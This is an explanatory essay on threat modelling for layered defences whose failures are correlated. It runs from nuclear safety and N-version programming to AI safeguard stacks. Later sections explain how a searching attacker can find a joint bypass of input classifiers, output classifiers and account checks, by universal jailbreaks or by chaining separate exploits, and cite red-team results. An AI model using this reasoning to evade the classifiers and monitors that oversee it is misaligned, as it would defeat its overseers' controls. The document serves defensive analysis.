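# Threat modelling when layered defences share weaknesses

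## Layered defences and the assumption under examination

Defence in depth is the practice of protecting a system with several safeguards, or layers, so that if one fails, others can still protect it. Armies, nuclear regulators, computer-security teams and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all use it. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail in different circumstances. Layers that tend to miss the same attacks are called correlated defences, and adding another layer of the same kind may help very little. Threat modelling for such systems starts from the pessimistic assumption that a capable attacker will look for a joint bypass and find the search worth the effort. A joint bypass is a single input or flaw, or a combination carried in one input, that gets past every layer.

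### Military and nuclear origins

Defence in depth began as a way to slow an advancing opponent with several lines of defence instead of one strong line, according to Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They date it to early in history. In the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, the commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, credits it more specifically to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough at the front.

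Nuclear engineers adopted the language during the Second World War. The people responsible for safety at the Manhattan Project's plutonium reactors at Hanford feared an explosive release of radiation, so they set up "lines of defense". These included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. The earliest use of "defense in depth" that Wellock found in the nuclear field dates from 1958. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied the term to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress in 1965.

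Unlike an army's lines of defence, which face an enemy, a reactor's face seized pumps, operators' mistakes and occasional earthquakes, and engineers can work out in advance how to keep one such failure from spreading. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship, where four reasonably reliable engines are less likely to all fail than a single engine is to fail, however carefully that engine is built, and mixing engine types lowers the risk further. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) uses cooling pumps to distinguish three properties. Redundancy means having several pumps, independence means giving them separate pipes and compartments, and diversity means driving some with motors and others with steam.

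The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels of defence, from preventing abnormal operation to emergency response outside the plant, and treats their independence from one another as a key element. Fires, floods and earthquakes, which it names as threats to that independence, can start an accident and also disable the equipment for coping with it, so designers must keep redundant safety systems physically apart. Chemical engineers apply a stricter rule in their layers of protection analysis, where a safeguard counts as a protection layer only if it is independent of the others.

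The reasoning behind layered defences is different in nuclear security than in nuclear safety, because security has to deal with an intruder. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that the barriers around a plant are not independent layers, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder and depend on a response. This is closer to how trenches work, with the layers buying time for somebody to act. The usual case for layering AI safeguards comes from safety engineering, as does its reliance on the layers being independent.

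### A guarded AI service

Defence in depth is now common advice for AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a core principle of risk management and notes that developers increasingly study and deploy models with filters and monitors around them. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual stack as a filter on incoming requests, a model trained to decline harmful ones, and a filter on the responses. Commercial services add checks on the account. The main threat to these defences is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehaviour, while others unblock a wide range of harmful outputs.

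Each layer works from different information, and a request meets them in roughly the following order.

The input classifier checks the request before the model generates an answer. It is often a language model itself. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers around Claude Opus 4 as language models, and at first they covered only biological weapons. A narrow scope keeps down the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks. An input classifier has to judge a request by its wording and apparent purpose, which may provide little evidence if the harm lies in the answer.

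The next layer is the model's own refusals. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, so this layer can use the whole conversation and everything the model knows about the subject. But it is also part of what it protects, because the same network produces both the refusals and the forbidden help. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of the protections around its model Astra, mentions a safeguard close to this layer, activation classifiers, which OpenAI introduced with an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Classifiers of this type read the numbers inside the network as it runs, rather than the text going in or out.

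The output classifier reads the response and can stop it. It is most likely to catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question and least likely to catch one that is disguised.

Account checks depend on who is asking. OpenAI has its model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses. Anthropic vets organisations for legitimacy, basic security and a record of compliance, and can exempt those that pass from some classifier actions. Such a check hinders strangers but lets trusted customers bypass other defences, so a stolen trusted account would be worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one.

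A further layer of monitors works after the exchange is over. Anthropic uses classifiers here that are more powerful than would be practical to run in real time, to identify jailbreaks and attempts at them. They run too late to block the answer, but they can help the company fix the weakness. Monitors can also compare many requests or accounts. This batch-level monitoring is useful because an attacker can divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

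To get through these defences, an attacker needs an input that passes the first classifier, gets the model to help, and produces a response that passes the second classifier, all from an account that raises no alarm. These requirements can conflict. Disguising a request enough to fool a filter may also leave the model unable to give a useful answer, and Anthropic regards jailbreaks that badly reduce a model's abilities as unlikely to help a dangerous user. This conflict is a reason to layer defences even if the layers don't fail independently.

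### Threat models and high-value targets

A threat model states who might attack a system, with what access and for what gain. Building one is largely a process of narrowing, which *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes as going from a broad category of harm, such as cyber attack, to particular pathways.

One product may need several threat models. For misuse of Claude Opus 4 through the ordinary service, Anthropic considered people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wanted help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, it considered criminal hacking groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and insiders with limited access. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, which are among the attackers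 with the most time and money to search at length for weaknesses. A finding that the protections meet the standard therefore does not show whether they would stop such programmes.

An attacker's access includes knowledge of the defence. Two recent attempts to measure how safeguards fail together make opposite choices on this point. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) examined checks on the actions of AI agents, which are models that use software tools on a user's behalf. Yang's attacker controls the text of a proposed action but never adjusts it in response to the checks, and Yang warns deployers not to read the results as protection against an attacker who does. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) used an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew about each defence it faced. A miss rate is the share of a stated set of attacks that a layer lets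 through. That set depends on the attacker, so a miss rate from Yang's setting cannot stand in for one from Alotaibi and Ahmed's.

In a threat model, what an attacker stands to gain determines how long they will persist. Anthropic's consultations with biosecurity experts suggested that most of the danger lies in help with long processes that need repeated interactions, and its strongest protections are not meant to stop someone extracting a single commonly available fact. An attacker seeking help with a long process wants a universal jailbreak, one that works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain. Once a long search has found one, each further question takes almost no effort.

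A high-value target is a system whose compromise is valuable enough to justify that kind of search. Astra is a clear example. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that the model, if it has suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many strongly defended systems and turn them into working attacks without a human directing every stage. Anyone who bypassed its safeguards could use that skill for as long as the bypass worked. The weights of such a model are also a high-value target, because a thief could run the model on other machines without the developer's classifiers and account checks. In that sense, weight theft is a joint bypass of every safeguard outside the model.

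Developers test their defences with a red team, people or programs that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The test is informative only to the extent that the red team resembles the attackers in the threat model, so an afternoon of testing reveals little about an attacker who has a year. Anthropic's standard calls for evidence that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to consistently obtain seriously dangerous help. The company also offers outside researchers rewards for finding universal jailbreaks.

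### Two senses of shared defence

A shared defence can mean one safeguard that protects many systems, or similar safeguards in several layers of one system. These raise different concerns, and either can occur without the other. For example, ten banks might all install the same set of five products, each very different from the others, while a laboratory might build a unique system that uses one AI model to filter at every stage.

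When systems share a defence, an attacker gains more from breaking it. Anthropic, for instance, keeps its real-time classifiers consistent across the outside platforms that offer its models. This ensures that no platform is an easier target than the rest, but a bypass found on one may well work on the others, which security researchers call transfer. Even a laborious search may be worthwhile if the resulting bypass works on enough targets.

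Similarity between layers helps an attacker, because one trick may work against several of them. Sometimes the similarity comes from a shared document. Anthropic builds its classifiers from what it calls a constitution, a written account of prohibited, borderline and permitted uses. It uses this document to generate training examples of both requests and responses, so an omission could leave the same gap in the screening of both. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to a less visible source. The safeguards they studied all wrap the same model, so an input that pushes the model out of its normal behaviour may also mislead several of the safeguards that depend on it. They treat this as a question for measurement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises a similar concern about software that AI models write, defend and test. If the same kind of model does all three jobs, the defender and the tester may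 overlook the flaws that the builder introduces.

### Accidents, attackers and the four claims

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". People who do estimate how much protection a stack provides tend to multiply the miss rates of its layers, which assumes that the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the result depends on this assumption. Ten unreliable safeguards can together be far safer than one good safeguard if they fail independently, but they are no better than any one of the ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai discuss methods of training AI systems to behave safely, but their reasoning applies equally to filters.

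Independence is sometimes a fair approximation for accidents, because nobody chooses where an accidental fire starts. An engineer can estimate from the records how often a fire would reach both sets of pumps, and put a wall between them. An arsonist studies the building first and lights the fire where the two sets of pipes run side by side. Accidents will seldom hit a small blind spot that two layers share, but an attacker who has found it can use it in every later attempt. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends independent, overlapping layers, but cautions in the same passage that defence in depth focuses on preventing accidents and is unlikely to be enough by itself.

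The case for assuming a joint bypass consists of four claims:

1. The layers share weaknesses, or have separate weaknesses that an attacker can combine.
2. An attacker who searches can find a joint bypass.
3. The target, or the number of targets behind the same defence, repays the search.
4. A defender should therefore rate the stack by its cheapest joint bypass and not by the product of its miss rates.

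Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Layers may share a blind spot that an outsider cannot find, for example because the service bans accounts after a few failed attempts. A bypass may be easy to find in a system that nobody has a reason to attack. An attacker can also defeat layers that have no weakness in common by combining methods that each deal with one layer, as McKenzie and colleagues demonstrated. Evidence that two safeguards fail on different inputs is therefore not enough to show that the system is secure.

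Extra layers can still help if the fourth claim is true. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything that the first admits, however correlated the two are. But the fourth claim changes how the defence is measured, from a probability obtained by multiplying miss rates to the hours, money, skill and access needed for the easiest joint bypass. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* already uses a similar measure, a curve relating the time an attacker spends on evasion to the number of harmful requests that succeed.

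## What it means for defences to fail together

The joint miss rate of a stack is the share of a set of attacks that every layer lets through. If an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of the set, multiplying their miss rates gives 1%. But the output filter matters only for attacks that get past the input filter, and its miss rate on those may differ from its overall rate. If it misses 10% of them, the joint miss rate is 1%, but if it misses 80%, the joint miss rate is 8%.

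### Correlation between two layers

Suppose that layer A misses a share p of the attacks in a stated set, and layer B misses a share q. Pick an attack at random from the set and give each layer a score of 1 if it misses the attack and 0 if it stops it. The correlation between the layers, r, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between these two scores. Rearranging the definition of that coefficient gives the joint miss rate:

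P(both miss) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The term pq comes from the multiplication rule, and the rest of the formula corrects it. The square root is the product of the two scores' standard deviations, and r measures how much the scores rise and fall together. When r is 0, the correction is zero and the layers are independent.

For two layers that each miss 10%, pq is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. The joint miss rate is 1% at r = 0, 5.5% at r = 0.5 and 10% at r = 1. At r = 0.5, layer B misses 55% of the attacks that get past layer A, although it misses only 10% of the whole set. At r = 1, it stops none of the attacks that get past layer A. The correlation can also be negative, and if the two layers never miss the same attack, r is about −0.11 and the joint miss rate is zero.

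The joint miss rate cannot exceed the lowest single miss rate, because an attack that passes every layer has also passed the best one. A defender who knows nothing about correlation can therefore still use that rate as an upper limit for that set of attacks.

Because of this ceiling, r can reach 1 only when the layers have equal miss rates. If layer A misses 10% and layer B misses 2%, the joint miss rate is at most 2%, when layer A misses everything that layer B misses. Layer A then adds no protection beyond layer B's, yet the formula gives a moderate-looking r of 0.43.

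For a given correlation r, multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor when each layer misses fewer attacks. With r = 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks have a joint miss rate of 1.9%, about twice the 1% obtained by multiplication. If each layer misses one attack in a thousand, the same r gives a joint miss rate of about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplication.

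With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how many attacks will pass every layer. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and no two are correlated, multiplication predicts that 0.1% of attacks will pass all three. The true figure could be anything from zero to 1%, depending on how many of the 1% of attacks that pass any two layers also pass the third.

Testing can establish a joint miss rate only if the rate is fairly high. To be 95% confident that a stack misses fewer than one attack in a million, a tester would need to run about three million attacks from the set without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli made this point about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments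 for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. Anyone who claims that a stack misses one attack in a billion has therefore probably multiplied together miss rates that were measured separately for each layer.

### Inputs that are hard for every layer

Layers can fail together even if their builders never met or copied each other. The standard explanation comes from *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a report from NASA's Langley Research Center. The report examines N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. Supporters of this method hoped that the programs would fail independently, as separate pieces of hardware often do when they wear out.

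Eckhardt and Lee began with the inputs. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that a population of programmers might write which would fail on x. This number measures how hard the input is. Now draw two programs at random from the population and run both on x. The choice of one program has no influence on the choice of the other, so the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaged over all the inputs the programs will meet, this gives:

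P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The multiplication rule keeps only the square of the average, so it is correct when the variance is zero, meaning every input that can occur is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They illustrated the effect of variance with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, equally common condition. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses rather than 25%, because the condition affects them both.

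The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose that 90% of the attacks in a set are easy to stop, and each layer misses any one of them with probability 0.01. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses any one of them with probability 0.91. Suppose also that the layers fail independently on any given attack. Each layer alone then has a miss rate of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91, or 10%. Two layers together have a miss rate of 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or 8.3%, and three layers have a miss rate of 7.5%.

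| Number of layers | Joint miss rate by multiplication | Joint miss rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 3.9% |

The extra layers do so little because the first layer stops nearly all the easy attacks. Of the attacks that get past it, 91% are hard, and each further layer stops only 9% of hard attacks. The correlation between the failures of any two layers in the example is 0.81, even if the layers share no code, data or supplier. These averages hold only for the stated mix of easy and hard attacks, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can change that mix.

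Multiplying failure rates can give a badly wrong answer even when no input defeats more than a small share of the programs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no input defeats more than 10% of the programs, and an average program fails on only two inputs in ten thousand. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude. In their model, it falls by about two orders of magnitude. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, compared with five if failures were independent. They warned against treating a low overall rate of shared errors as a sign of independence, because the effect depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs. For the same reason, they doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe a system.

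Their result is about the average over many possible pairs of programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and then they do better together than independence predicts. The result also assumes a majority vote, where adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely on any input that more than half of the population gets wrong. In a stack where any layer can block an attack, an extra layer cannot raise the joint miss rate, although it can add false refusals.

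### Other kinds of joint failure

Correlation describes how often layers miss the same attacks, but not why. Engineers have separate names for some of the ways a whole system can fail.

A single point of failure is a component whose failure defeats the system whatever the other components do. The voting mechanism in N-version programming is an example. If it passes on a wrong answer, the system fails however many of the programs were right, even if the programs' own failures are uncorrelated. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the voting mechanism is perfect.

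In a common-cause failure, one event or flaw disables several components at once. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all parts of a triply redundant system.

A cascading failure spreads from one component to the next, even if they had no weakness in common beforehand. For example, a pump might burst, flood the room and short out the motor of the pump beside it.

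Common causes and cascades produce correlated failures, and so do hard inputs, even when no component is broken. Two filters can work as intended, share no parts and have no effect on each other, yet both pass the same misleading request. An engineer can find a shared power supply or a single voting mechanism by studying a system diagram, but to find inputs that are hard for every layer, the engineer must run the same attacks through all the layers and compare the results for each attack.

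### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another. They wrote 27 programs, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, which differed between programs so that a common test would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

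The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, which required a test statistic above 2.33. Theirs was about 100.

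Some pairs failed together much more often than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all of those 323. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Their joint failure rate equalled the lower of their two single rates, which is the ceiling described above, although the correlation between them was only 0.59.

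Programmers who never spoke to each other made some of the same mistakes, so their programs could fail together. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways, depending on which point is in the middle. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult.

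Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where researchers had developed the N-version method, objected to the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after presenting their results. The critics considered the experiment a classroom exercise that was too small and involved too little testing. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and Lyu also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs written in six languages, in which only one identical pair was found among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

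Knight and Leveson replied that independence depends on whether the programs fail on the same inputs, so counting identical faults does not test it. In their own experiment, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, had caused failures on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict this, since a hard input can lead different programmers to make different mistakes. The UCLA researchers had not published failure rates, and their 64-page specification fixed many of the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ.

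Knight and Leveson's strongest evidence was a replication in which a NASA-led group, including their critic Kelly, ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, because none of the results it quotes from the critics comes from a statistical test of independence. Whether a stricter development process would reduce shared failures remained an open question, and Knight and Leveson said that nobody had yet run the controlled experiment that could answer it.

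Redundancy still helped in their experiment. On average, a vote among three of their programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have implied an improvement of around 600 times. The inputs were random and followed a pattern of use that people at Boeing considered realistic, so the experiment measured how often hard inputs occur when nobody is attacking the programs.

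### Malware that several antivirus engines miss

Antivirus software provides a test closer to security. Many companies make products for the same job, and anyone can run the same file through all of them. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) used 1,599 pieces of malware that had spread to honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attacks, between February and August 2008. They submitted each one daily for about a month to 32 antivirus engines through VirusTotal, a web service that scans files with many products.

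No engine detected everything, and only one of the 1,599 samples was caught by every engine on every day. The hardest sample got past 21 of the 32 engines at least once, but no sample got past all of them. Gashi and colleagues then examined all 496 pairs of engines, counting a sample as detected if either engine raised an alarm. Of these, 91 missed nothing, and 163 did better than the best single engine. But pairing weak engines achieved little. Of the 15 pairs drawn from the six worst engines, 14 still missed at least a tenth of submissions.

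In *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues reanalysed the same data without those six engines to avoid overstating the case for diversity. About a quarter of the 325 possible pairs of the remaining 26 engines missed nothing, and so did 52% of the possible groups of three. No sample escaped 15 of the 26 engines on the same day, so any 15 together would have caught every sample.

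The samples that remained difficult matter more for estimating joint miss rates than these encouraging figures. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) calculates the share of scans that missed each sample, which is close to a direct measurement of Eckhardt and Lee's θ. For the ten best engines, this share was zero for at least three-quarters of the samples. Yet these engines still missed the hardest samples more than half the time, and some samples were as hard for them as for all 32 engines. Choosing better engines removed most misses on easy samples, but the hard samples remained. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in N-version programming, where debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike.

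A repetition four years later gave a less favourable result. In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013) collected 922 samples from honeypots in four countries in August 2012 and sent them to 42 engines. They then analysed combinations of the best 35. Fewer than 12% of pairs and fewer than 24% of groups of three detected every sample. Some samples escaped as many as 31 engines, so only a group of at least 32 was certain to detect them all.

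This happened even though most of the engines were accurate individually. Eight of them missed fewer than one submission in ten thousand, and an engine in the middle of the ranking missed about one in five hundred. If two engines like that failed independently, they would be unlikely to share even one miss in the roughly 20,000 submissions that each received. Multiplying the engines' miss rates predicts that most pairs would share no misses, but nearly nine in ten pairs shared at least one.

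Both datasets have limits that affect the size of the correlation. The researchers tested only the part of each product that compares files with known signatures, and they had no harmless files for measuring false alarms. Many of the 1,599 samples from 2008 were probably variants of the same malware. Gashi and colleagues sorted 1,054 of them into 81 families, so there were far fewer distinct threats than samples. VirusTotal also passes poorly detected samples to the antivirus companies, which helps their engines detect those samples later but can make the engines more alike.

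The samples in these studies were whatever malware was circulating. Some of the attackers behind it had used techniques that alter the malware each time it spreads, but nobody in the studies was trying to build a file that would get past a particular set of engines. The miss rates therefore describe ordinary infections better than an attack on a chosen target.

### Shared mistakes among language models

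N-version programming means writing the same program several times. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was always a major obstacle to this, and that people have started to experiment again now that language models write code cheaply. Whether different models make the same mistakes matters for these experiments and for AI safeguards built from language models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. For each pair of models, it took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Including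 the other questions would have overstated how similar their errors were, because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which had no published connection that Kim and colleagues knew of, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after allowing for shared companies and architectures.

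In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They used a different measure, CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that comes from both models being accurate and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, whereas Kim and colleagues used only the chosen answer. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, strengthens the link between capability and similar mistakes.

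Part of this agreement could come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the true answer, and the scoring will count this as a shared mistake. The effect would grow with accuracy, because more accurate models make fewer other mistakes.

These measurements also differ from joint miss rates. They cover only questions that both models got wrong, and they show how often the wrong answers match. A filter can only block or pass, so two filters that both miss an attack always give the same wrong answer. A defender needs to know how often both miss. High agreement on wrong answers suggests that the models go wrong for similar reasons, but no formula converts 60% agreement into a value of r for two safeguards.

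Counts of questions that every model gets wrong are closer to what a defender needs. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it compared got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Even if each model had been wrong on 80% of the questions, independent errors would have produced only about three questions that all 37 got wrong. The 160 therefore resemble the hard attacks in the worked example, though the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

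Kim and colleagues also simulated a case where applicants get no interviews only if every employer's model rejects them. They had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. Each simulated employer used a model picked at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% got none. This figure overstates the shared error, because some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, and several employers may have used the same model. Still, it shows that multiplying individual rejection rates can greatly underestimate the chance of 20 rejections when all 20 decisions depend on the same document.

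In the study's closest experiment to one AI layer checking another, language models acted as judges and graded other models' answers. Every judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. An output classifier that shares a model's errors about what is dangerous could let that model's dangerous answers through in the same way, although the study did not test such classifiers.

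Newer models still have this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions.

The vote goes wrong whenever a majority shares a mistake, but a stack in which any layer can block an attack fails only when every layer makes the same mistake. The 1.6% would be the relevant figure for such a stack, but the stack would have to block whenever a single layer objected, even if that layer was mistaken. Both figures come from questions written to test legal knowledge. As in the other studies of language models, nobody had searched for questions that all the models would get wrong.

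## How a searching attacker changes the arithmetic

A joint miss rate is an average over a stated set of attacks, but an attacker can keep trying inputs until one passes every layer, then reuse it. The risk then depends on whether the attacker can find such an input, however rare it is in the defender's sample.

### Averages and worst cases

In the earlier example of easy and hard attacks, ten layers had a joint miss rate of 3.9%. That figure depended on nine attacks in ten being easy. An attacker who sends only hard ones gets through 39% of the time (0.91^10). The attacker can do better if each layer always gives the same verdict on the same input. Some hard attacks then pass all ten layers every time, and an attacker who finds one can send only that one. The stack's joint miss rate is then 100% on the attacker's traffic, though it is still 3.9% on the defender's test set.

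Even a large test with no joint misses is reassuring mainly about attackers who try far fewer inputs than the tester did, and only if they search at random. After n random attacks without a joint miss, a tester can be 95% confident only that the joint-miss rate is below about 3/n. If the rate is just below 3/n, an attacker who makes n random attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The chance is 26% with a tenth as many attempts and 3% with a hundredth.

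### Four premises

The argument against relying on a sampled rate has four premises:

1. At least one input that the attacker can send passes every layer.
2. The attacker can find it with the attempts available.
3. It keeps working for long enough to be of use.
4. The help or access it provides is still worth having.

If all four are true, a low joint miss rate on a sample puts no limit on how often the attacker succeeds.

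The easiest premise to accept is that a joint bypass exists, and independence between the layers doesn't refute it. If two independent layers each miss 1% of a large set of attacks, together they miss about 0.01% of the set, and every attack in that 0.01% is a joint bypass. The set contains no joint bypass only if the layers never miss the same attack, and even then there may be one outside the set. A password check has a bypass by design, the right password, so its security depends entirely on how hard that password is to guess. A perfect layer would make the premise false, but Anthropic's researchers accept that no defence against jailbreaks is perfectly robust.

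Tests by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) show how a long search can turn up a rare bypass. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they report on red teams that tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's by their scoring. Against an older system with separate input and output classifiers, the red teams found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Against a newer system, in which a classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, they found five in 569,000.

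Each success, though it came only once in every 50,000 or 100,000 queries, was an attack that worked on most of the questions, so a table of miss rates could make these successes look negligible. The red teams in Anthropic's reward programme found no single jailbreak that got the newer system to answer all eight questions in detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Both groups faced the same defence, so the different results came from who was searching and how.

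How long a bypass keeps working depends largely on the defender. A company that notices a new jailbreak and blocks it within an hour leaves the attacker at most an hour to use it. Blocking it quickly helps most when harm builds up over many exchanges, and least when a single success is enough, as in the theft of a model's weights.

### Three routes through a stack

An attacker can get past several layers in three ways, and only one of them requires the layers to have a weakness in common.

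With a common weakness, one feature of the input misleads every layer. The hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model are of this type. If such inputs are frequent enough in a test set, they show up as a positive correlation between the layers' failures.

An attacker can also combine separate weaknesses in one input. Suppose every message has two parts. Layer A reads only the first part and accepts one possible first part in a thousand. Layer B reads only the second part and also accepts one in a thousand. If the parts are random, the layers are independent, and one message in a million passes both. But an attacker who has found an acceptable first part and an acceptable second part can join them into a message that passes both layers.

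Anthropic's older system was open to attacks of this type. Its input classifier read only requests and its output classifier read only answers, and Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that got past both in one exchange. They then tried a single classifier that read the answer together with the request. Red teams found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four. The improvement could be chance, and the new classifier also used a larger model to read the answers. Still, one layer that read the whole exchange seems to have done at least as well as two layers that each read half of it.

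The remaining route is a sequence of separate exploits. The attacker defeats one layer, keeps whatever that gains them, and then works on the next. A burglar might copy a gate key one week and watch somebody type the alarm code the next. On an AI service, an attacker might steal a trusted customer's account and then need a jailbreak only for the remaining layers. The defender's loss is the same as in a joint bypass, although this isn't strictly one because no single input passes every layer.

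The burglar can still get in even if the gate lock and the alarm fail for unrelated reasons. Their independence would help if the burglar had to defeat both at once and start again after every failure. Defeating them one after the other does take time, however, and the owner may notice the copied key and change the lock, much as trenches gave an army time to respond.

A defender who has tested only for correlation has therefore examined one of the three routes.

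### The value of feedback

The length of a search depends on what the attacker learns from each failure. Suppose a stack has three independent layers, each of which lets through one candidate input in a thousand. An attacker who draws fresh candidates at random, and sees only whether the whole attempt succeeded, needs on average 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 attempts, or one billion.

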